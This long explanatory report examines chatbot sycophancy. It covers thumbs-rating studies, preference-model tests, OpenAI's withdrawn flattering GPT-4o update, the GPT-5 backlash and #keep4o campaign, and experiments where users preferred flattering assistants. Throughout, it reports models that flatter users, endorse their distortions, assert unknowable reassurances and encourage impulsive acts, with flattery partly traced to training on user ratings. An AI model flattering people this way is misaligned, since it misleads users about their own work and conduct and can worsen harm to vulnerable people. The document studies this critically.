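Both results partly follow from how the researchers identified the cases. They identified regretted actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who have just said "you made me do stupid things" will naturally give a thumbs-down. They identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are likely to come with a thumbs-up. According to Anthropic's summary, users rate conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them, but someone who sent Claude's message and was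 glad of it wouldn't have counted as a case. The study therefore doesn't show how people in general feel after taking a chatbot's advice.

The paper also reports that ratings fell where users had adopted value judgements that weren't their own. This finding is weaker still, because the researchers found no such cases in the December sample and couldn't find a confirmed example to check their test against when they were developing it.

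The study also shares the usual problems of thumbs ratings, one of which is that few people give them. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a public trial of an earlier Meta chatbot in which 69% of users never rated anything, even though the response was fairly high.

People who leave ratings may also differ from other users in ways that affect the result. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied in practical conversations and 80% in emotional ones. In practical conversations, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating, so 80% of the ratings are positive. In emotional conversations, satisfied users are twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, perhaps because a thumbs-up feels like saying thank you. Then 89% of those ratings are positive, even though users are no happier than in practical conversations. The consistency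 across topics makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but warmth can also vary within a topic.

Regret is harder still to observe, because the study could detect it only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Suppose 100 people send a message Claude wrote and 40 come to regret it. If one in ten of those 40 goes back to say so, the researchers will find four cases. They will miss anyone who opened a new conversation, complained to a friend or stopped using Claude. Many users will also have pressed thumbs-up before sending the message, and few people go back to change a rating.

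### Whether a preference model corrects for this

Developers can train a chatbot with a preference model that also takes account of honesty and harm, instead of using raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would steer a chatbot away from these replies.

The researchers wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a distorting reply, for example by asking the chatbot to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported the distortion. The researchers then used the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best reply from larger and larger groups. If the model scored distorting replies lower than others, they would become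 less common among its choices as the groups grew.

Their frequency didn't change much. The preference model therefore didn't have the bias that the raw ratings suggest, but it didn't correct the chatbot's existing tendency either. The test was limited because its prompts were artificial and Opus sometimes judged nearly identical replies differently, which could hide a modest preference in either direction.

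The paper prints four pairs of replies in which the preference model gave the higher score to the reply Opus had judged worse. In one, a tired user with a report due hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The reply that tells the user to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes scored 0.838. The other reply, which gives almost the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable, scored −0.139.

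The preference model may not have been wrong here. The user had asked for a decision, and most people would probably be glad afterwards that they were told to have lunch. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could partly reflect "a robust human desire to defer". But deciding for the user would be much more worrying if the question were whether to leave a spouse. If a preference model scores only how good a reply seems at the time, its scores don't directly reflect which of those decisions people later regret. The researchers suggest also training preference models on users' long-term outcomes, which would require developers to find out what happened after the conversation ended.

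## The GPT-4o update that users liked in tests and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had preferred in tests, although some of its staff had advised against releasing it. It began withdrawing that version three days later, after complaints that the chatbot was absurdly flattering. Reporters and OpenAI have described how this happened, but OpenAI has published few of the figures behind its decisions to release and withdraw the version.

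### From the candidates to the rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose it. Engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety with some users. A version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

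Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, says OpenAI's decision to start tracking use in early 2023 was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, how many users returned each day and week had become an important measure. A spokesperson said that OpenAI watches it because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". In the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, this is only partly true, since people can keep using an assistant that does less for them than another would.

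OpenAI staff then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check", in which they talk to a model and judge how it comes across. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was off. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

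OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Overruling a specific warning is a worse mistake than overruling a vague one.

A sycophancy test might have settled the argument. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. But OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before release, so the staff who objected had only their impressions as evidence against good scores and a successful A/B test, and OpenAI chose to launch the update.

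OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

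Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

### How OpenAI explained the flattery

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer account, published on 2 May, describes what went wrong in training.

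The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes rate agreeable replies more highly.

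Changes that are harmless separately can do this together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a plain reply 0.10 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.04. Any one change leaves the plain reply ahead by 0.06, but all three put the flattering reply ahead by 0.02, and training begins to make flattery more common.

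OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have helped tip the model into sycophancy when combined. It "believed" that the primary signal had lost influence, and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. It stated without qualification that it had added the thumbs signal and that it had launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

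Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That may well be right, but neither of OpenAI's statements includes results from training the same model without the thumbs signal. That comparison would show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. The programmer Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. But OpenAI's first statement describes learning from these ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models. The company may have used them differently before, or given them less weight.

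The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal.

### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced" behaviour. That version, known to staff as GG, dated from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was one of the versions Altman meant when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI restored it anyway because reverting to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

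GG had probably also been popular with voters. Latent Space's *Please stop forcing Clippy on those who want Anton*, an essay in a newsletter for AI engineers, notes that a ChatGPT version dated 26 March, presumably GG, scored 1408 on Arena's leaderboard. That was 123 points above an earlier GPT-4o, which means it would win about 67% of direct contests between the two. Voters may not have been rewarding flattery, since better answers could explain much of the lead. Still, the lead shows that a company can have good reasons to keep a model whose personality it dislikes, because the personality and the abilities belong to the same model.

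The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left a good deal of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the trouble the reporters describe that spring and summer. Some of the people affected came back every day for hours, and a measure of daily return would have counted them as satisfied.

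### Parakhin's recollection

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, offered another explanation for flattering chatbots while people were arguing about HH. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* reports his recollection that when his team was first adding memory to a chatbot, it planned to let users see and edit the profiles the system wrote about them. People reacted badly to descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback]," he wrote.

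The Decoder took him to be describing ChatGPT, but Willison (2025), who quotes the same recollection, says he was talking about Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose chatbot used OpenAI's technology. Latent Space also found it unclear how far he could speak for OpenAI. His story is one person's memory of a different product, and OpenAI described nothing like it in its statements about HH.

Parakhin is still a good example of someone whose own reaction conflicted with his general view. He had argued with his team about the profiles until they showed him his own, which "triggered me something awful". His reaction doesn't mean that users can't take candour, because being told that you have narcissistic tendencies is closer to an unrequested diagnosis than to honest feedback, and the diagnosis may be wrong. Ruth asked for bluntness about her job applications, and she could sincerely want that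 without wanting a chatbot's opinion of her character.

### Whether users changed their minds or disagreed with each other

The A/B test and the complaints seem to contradict each other. This may be because the same people liked the flattery at first and rejected it after thinking about it, or because most users liked it all along and a vocal minority did not.

People could easily have changed their minds as they learned more. Ruth might be delighted to read on Friday that her cover letter is brilliant, then see a screenshot of the cereal café on Saturday and realise that the compliment meant nothing. She couldn't have learned this from her own letter alone. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Reddit users describe catching ChatGPT's flattery by checking its answers against other sources or, in one case, by pretending to be someone else.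 Someone rating a single reply in an A/B test has little reason to run such checks.

People may also have tired of the praise. At the time, Latent Space described it as funny at first but "very quickly tiresome and patronizing". Latent Space also noted that complaints had drowned out some early positive reviews. The reviewers may have changed their minds, or they may still have liked the model while other people complained more loudly.

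The other explanation, that users disagreed with each other, fits the A/B test results, because an average can rise while some people are much worse off. Suppose 40% of users open the old version on a given day. Suppose also that 90% of users like the new version slightly more, and 42% of them open it. The other 10% dislike it, and only 30% of them open it. The overall rate rises to 40.8%, so the new version wins the test. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 10% of them would have been 50 million people.

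Posts on Reddit suggest that both kinds of user existed. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main forum about the chatbot. Posts about feeling attached to ChatGPT or treating it as a companion rose from 0.6% of the total in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025, the month of the backlash. Most of April came before HH, so that month's posts are mainly about earlier versions. But they show that many people were warming to ChatGPT's personality shortly before others demanded that OpenAI change it.

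Only data on individuals could show whether users changed their minds about HH or disagreed about it from the start. If people who chose HH in the test rated it lower a few weeks later, they had changed their minds. If they still liked it, and the complaints came from people who would have voted against it from the start, then users disagreed. OpenAI could presumably have checked some of this, but its statements don't include the size of HH's lead, the number of people in the test, how long it ran, or whether people used ChatGPT less over the weekend when HH was live. Even with usage data, a few days would be too short to reveal a slow reversal like the one in Facebook's notification trial, which took months.

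The safer explanation on this evidence is that users disagreed with each other. It requires only that tastes differ, which surveys of chatbot users have found repeatedly. Some people surely tired of the praise, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how many.

The rollback doesn't show whether most users liked HH. OpenAI said it acted because the model's behaviour "wasn't meeting our expectations", which is the company's own judgement. It could have withdrawn HH for that reason even if most users liked it.

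### How much weight complaints deserve

The number of complaints is a very poor measure of how many people are unhappy. If OpenAI received 50,000 complaints from its 500 million weekly users, 1% of users might dislike the update, with one in 100 of them complaining, or half might dislike it, with one in 5,000 of them complaining.

Public discussion of chatbots is also more often negative than positive. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts and classified the attitudes expressed towards particular models. Overall, 38% of the posts they classified were negative and 20% were positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from about 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. ChatGPT grew to 800 million weekly users over the same period, so complaints were a poor measure of its popularity.

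Users' posts do reflect changes in the products, though. Over about two years, the share of positive posts about Anthropic's models rose from roughly 20% to 35%, and the share of negative ones fell from 49% to 27%. A change in the level of complaint after a release is therefore more informative than the level itself.

The people who post are unrepresentative of users as a whole. Dai and colleagues note that Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated. The forum's posts came from 89,346 people, most of whom posted only once, so a few obsessive posters don't dominate it. But people tend to post about things that are new to them or that they feel strongly about. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints in the following week involved emotional uses of ChatGPT, such as therapy or companionship. According to OpenAI's figures, such uses make up about 2%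 of messages.

Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how much the change affected people. One could also conclude that a developer should discount the complaints heavily. Both conclusions can be right, because a group can be a small share of users and still have the most to lose. A vote count measures how many people prefer each version, but not how much they care.

Complaints and other public posts are probably most useful for finding problems that a company hasn't thought to measure. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method that, when run on the forum's history, would have raised an alert about the growth of therapy-related posts as early as 29 October 2024, about six months before the HH release. OpenAI said in its account of the rollback that it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

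### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two statements, OpenAI promised to:

- block a launch over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing by staff;
- include sycophancy tests in its checks before release, and improve its other offline tests and its A/B tests;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
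- sometimes offer an early version to users who volunteer to give direct feedback;
- announce even small updates, and explain their known limitations;
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it learns from feedback;
- let users choose from several default personalities.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is good evidence that the company began testing for sycophancy. It describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. So the GPT-4o version in use that summer, after the rollback, was still giving sycophantic replies three to four times as often as GPT-5.

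Unlike thumbs ratings, the new reward signal can penalise a reply that the user loved. But a model may learn to avoid what the scoring method detects as flattery while flattering people in other ways. The tests on real traffic reduce that worry only if OpenAI measured sycophancy differently there, and the card doesn't make clear whether it did.

OpenAI has also published safety tests for later updates to its default model. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress, it compared a new version of GPT-5 with the August version. It also published its own evaluations of an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, including tests of how the model treats teenagers. This is a clear improvement over the release of HH, which the company hardly explained.

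The promise to block launches is much harder to check. The sycophancy section of the GPT-5 card reports scores but no threshold at which OpenAI would have stopped the release. If the company shelved a popular version because staff disliked its personality, outsiders might never hear about it. The real test would be another model like HH, with excellent A/B results and no objection except a few employees' unease.

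OpenAI introduced a choice of personalities, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", but also kept return visits as a target. In October 2025, an internal "Code Orange" memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, so employees who object to a popular version may still have to argue against that goal.

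## GPT-5 and the demand to bring GPT-4o back

OpenAI faced the opposite complaint a little over three months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. On 7 August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, validated users less and pushed back on delusions. Many users called the new model cold and asked for the old one. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, some of them kept choosing it for months, so their use matched what they had said they wanted. Both went against OpenAI's judgement about which model was better for them.

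### The withdrawal and the return

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During the launch demonstration for GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 as the new default for all logged-in users. Paying users still had a menu of models, but at first it offered only versions of GPT-5.

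A Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped them through anxiety and depression, in a post that got 10,000 upvotes. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Sam Altman promised to bring the model back on 10 August, the Sunday after the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that it returned only for paying subscribers.

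On 15 August OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer because users had said it "felt too formal", according to a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The company promised "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery", and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. But "good question" is flattery when the question is ordinary, and OpenAI didn't explain how the model would distinguish good questions from ordinary ones. Some people had liked GPT-5 as it was. The reviewer in BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) didn't mind the colder manner, and Tom's Guide reported a backlash against the warmer one.

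### What the campaigners wanted

People who wanted GPT-4o back posted under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 381 accounts, dated between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. The 27% is close to the 30.5% of complaints on Reddit that involved emotional uses.

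Some users were attached to GPT-4o in particular. One who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) called the model "a friend of my heart". Others had practical complaints. Someone who used GPT-4o as a creative partner called its sudden removal a blow to the business, and another user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

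Many users objected to losing the choice itself, and one compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes a child's plate away. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%). Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 52% used it. Lai suggests that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. That is plausible, but people who already think of an issue in terms of rights are also more likely to write "forced", so the wording can't show which came first.

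Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Posts could count towards two reasons. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% included a call for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% included a request for access to the model.

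These percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts. One person rechecked 200 of them and agreed moderately well with a panel of models about the reasons, but Wu hadn't yet run the same check on the demands. In a campaign document, the #Keep4o Community (2026) asks OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users or sell access to it as an add-on. The document also cites 61,846 analysed posts, so it probably relies on the same data and shouldn't count as separate evidence of what users wanted.

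Users who wanted GPT-4o back often cited both their attachment to it and the loss of capability. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, suggests interpreting the campaign as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". But Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* found that many critics of GPT-5 talked about poor performance and lost choice, while its supporters dismissed them as lonely. Missing a companion can also be a good reason to want it back, unless the companion was doing harm.

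### The safety case against GPT-4o

When OpenAI discussed ChatGPT's safety, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Its tests had also found that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies far less often. One OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in a post on X and hoped it would die soon.

An outside comparison partly supported the claim that GPT-5 was safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models in October 2025. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition. But it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, a serious gap for people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

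In a sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of mania or psychosis in 0.07% of users, and signs of an unusually strong attachment to the chatbot in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those rates would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some mental health professionals think the company may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

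These estimates are limited evidence about GPT-4o because OpenAI analysed the sample after it had released GPT-5, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no earlier figure for comparison. The estimates also include signs of a problem whether or not the chatbot caused it. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 also had plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

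The safety case against GPT-4o is still reasonable, since the model flattered people more and was worse at detecting when they were unwell. But neither OpenAI's estimates nor the campaign's testimonies show how many people it helped and how many it harmed.

For a while OpenAI tried a compromise in which subscribers could choose GPT-4o but wouldn't always get it. In September 2025 it began moving some sensitive conversations to another model, whichever model the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it when they most wanted it. In Wu's data, about a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to this switching or to similar interventions.

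### "Code Orange" and a warmer default

In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT more like a friend again. That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to it, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

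OpenAI publicly described its aim as "healthy engagement" and treated return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But making return visits a target gives staff a reason to raise them by any means that works, including a friendlier manner that doesn't make the answers more useful. Research that OpenAI carried out with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although unhappy people may use it more.

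On 12 November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, with a warmer default. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) attributes the change to user feedback that people wanted an AI that was "enjoyable to talk to". A warmer default also suited the growth target, but the target can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had started making GPT-5 warmer two months before the memo.

One example in that announcement shows how a warmer tone can change what a reply claims. A user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5's reply is that "most people probably didn't think that". GPT-5.1's reply, which OpenAI presented as "warmer and more empathetic", is "no, they didn't", and it adds that such moments make the user more likeable. Neither reply could be based on knowledge of what the colleagues thought, but only GPT-5's expresses any doubt.

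### The retirement and the 0.1% figure

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored the model for subscribers who needed time to move their work and who preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

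The 0.1% figure understates the demand, because only paying subscribers could open the model menu, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Subscribers also had to seek GPT-4o out, and it had become less reliable because ChatGPT switched sensitive conversations to another model. Even so, most subscribers evidently didn't want GPT-4o enough to pick it from a menu, despite the campaign to bring it back.

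The figure may also explain why OpenAI cared more about the default than about the old model. If all these people had left, OpenAI would have lost roughly 0.1% of its daily users, while the target in the memo was a 5% gain.

The campaign's posts peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. Three months after OpenAI had made the default warmer, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were in revolt partly because of the newer model's "comparatively cold personality". Users had 15 days' notice of the retirement, and OpenAI later gave users of another old model, o3, 90 days.

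OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o remained available through the API, which lets programmers use OpenAI's models in their own software. But according to Wu, on 17 February the company removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so people who turned to the API got an older model than the one they missed.

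### Changes of tone in 2026

OpenAI kept adjusting the default after that. The table lists the main changes in tone it announced from January to October 2026. Most entries come from its release notes, and the last is from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies them.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Did OpenAI cite user feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 becomes more conversational | No |
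| 10 February | GPT-5.2 becomes "more measured and grounded" | No |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 moralises less and gives less unasked-for reassurance | Yes |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 uses fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" | No |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 sounds more natural and uses fewer emoji | No |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 becomes more natural in everyday chat, with fewer bullet points | No |
| August | GPT-5.6 keeps the same tone in quick and longer answers | No |
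| 29 October | GPT-6 becomes more concise and flatters less, on some plans | No |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced the March change, says users had found GPT-5.2 preachy and that its tone could feel "cringe". When asked why someone couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 had begun by assuring the user, "you're not broken". Five weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had said that what GPT-4o's admirers wanted had helped shape GPT-5.2. Perhaps different users were complaining, or perhaps people who wanted warmth didn't want this kind. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't published counts of the feedback.

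OpenAI published GPT-5.3's reply to the same question as an improvement. The reply dropped the opening reassurance but still flattered the user, claiming that dating in the city is harder for "high-quality people" and that "you might not be the problem".

The October change applied to people on the Free and Go plans and those who weren't signed in. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, those subscribers get a version of GPT-6 called Sol, while Free and Go users get one called Luna. OpenAI may have left Sol alone because Luna flattered users more, not because it wanted to keep the flattery for Plus and Pro subscribers. The November release notes for GPT-6.2 in the API mention no change of tone.

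### Menus of personalities

When Altman announced the warmer GPT-5, he wrote that the "real solution" was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more. GPT-5 had launched with the optional personalities Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd (Axios, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*, 2025). With GPT-5.1, OpenAI renamed these and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. On 19 December 2025 (Dataconomy, 2025), it added controls that let users set warmth and enthusiasm separately to more, less or default (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*).

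These controls let someone who misses GPT-4o's warmth have more of it without imposing it on everyone else. The controls do much less for people who miss GPT-4o itself, because no setting will turn GPT-5.2 into Rui.

OpenAI hasn't said how many people change ChatGPT's default personality. The best clue is that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses, which fits how rarely people change settings on social media. To make changing it easier, OpenAI has ChatGPT offer to save a preference when someone asks for a certain tone in conversation. That should help people who would never look for the menu, but it could also save a tone that someone wanted only briefly.

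It is also unclear how much a preset changes besides tone. Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, says in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the model has the same capabilities whichever preset a user picks. But an equally capable model can still give a more generous verdict. The coffee example shows how easily that can happen when a whole model becomes warmer, and a Friendly preset could have a similar effect. Having each preset judge the same flawed cover letter would test this, but the GPT-5.1 announcement reports no such test.

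OpenAI also decides what the options are and what each one does. Ruth, who wants no praise on her job applications, might choose Candid, but the menu describes it as "direct and encouraging", and she asked the chatbot to leave out encouragement. Efficient, with warmth and enthusiasm turned down, would probably suit her better. If she does nothing, she gets the default, whose tone OpenAI changed repeatedly in 2026.

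The company could base the default personality on users' choices, as it did with a setting in ChatGPT's health feature. In September 2026 it changed the default so that, for new connections, the chatbot could use health data without asking each time. It said more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen this. The same method would work less well for personality if few users choose one. If 5% of users picked a preset and 60% of those picked Friendly, making Friendly the default would follow the choice of only 3% of users, and the company would know almost nothing about what the other 95% wanted.

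## Experiments on whether people prefer an assistant that flatters them

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, it changed the model's tone and abilities at the same time, so the protests couldn't show how much people had liked the flattery. Experimenters can isolate flattery better by randomly assigning people to versions of the same model that differ only in their instructions about how readily to agree. Several teams have done this. Some found a clear preference for flattery, while others found none or a slight dislike. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what each team compared the flattering assistant with.

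### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot either took their side or didn't.

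The table shows how much the flattering replies raised or lowered people's answers on seven-point scales. The middle column comes from one of the two imagined-dispute experiments, which had 804 participants. The other experiment had similar results.

| Outcome | Imagined disputes | Participants' own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
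| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Flattery also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault. When participants drafted a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval did so, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

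In the imagined disputes, outsiders had decided the participant was at fault, so less willingness to apologise was probably a bad result. The real conflicts are harder to judge because nobody had heard the other person's side, and some participants may not have owed an apology.

The last row of the table shows how likely participants said they were to go back to the AI with similar questions. The researchers didn't observe whether anyone did. The paper's claim that sycophancy "drives engagement" goes beyond this evidence if engagement means measured use.

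The live-chat experiment was closer to a test of an ordinary chatbot against a disapproving one than of a flattering chatbot against an ordinary one. The flattering chatbot endorsed people's conduct about as often as leading commercial models, which are already very agreeable, and the other chatbot disapproved of what the user had done. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of those commercial models forum posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster's conduct 51% of the time on average. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

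### A choice of three styles

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, five hundred people described a personal situation and then tried three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o for three turns each. One version supported their views, another stayed impartial, and the third questioned their reasoning. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the version that supported their views, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the order of the versions nor the topic made a significant difference.

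People who chose the flattering version tended to say that it understood them and was easy to talk to, not that its advice was more useful. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective.

In another experiment in the same paper, 228 people rated how much they valued different kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They rated practical information about equally important from both, but they valued understanding and validation much less from an AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations). The flattering version was best at providing those two qualities. This looks like another gap between what people say they want and what they choose, but different people answered the two questions, and someone can consistently want understanding mainly from friends and still enjoy it from a chatbot.

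The majority for flattery was fairly small, since 45.4% chose one of the other two. Three turns are also too few for anyone to find out whether the advice works. The neutral version was probably plainer than the chatbots people are used to, because the researchers ran its replies through the model a second time to remove any remaining affirmation.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which participants also preferred chatbots that validated their political views to ones that challenged them. They thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Here too, though, the agreeable chatbots were compared with ones that argued with the user.

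### Adding flattery to an ordinary assistant

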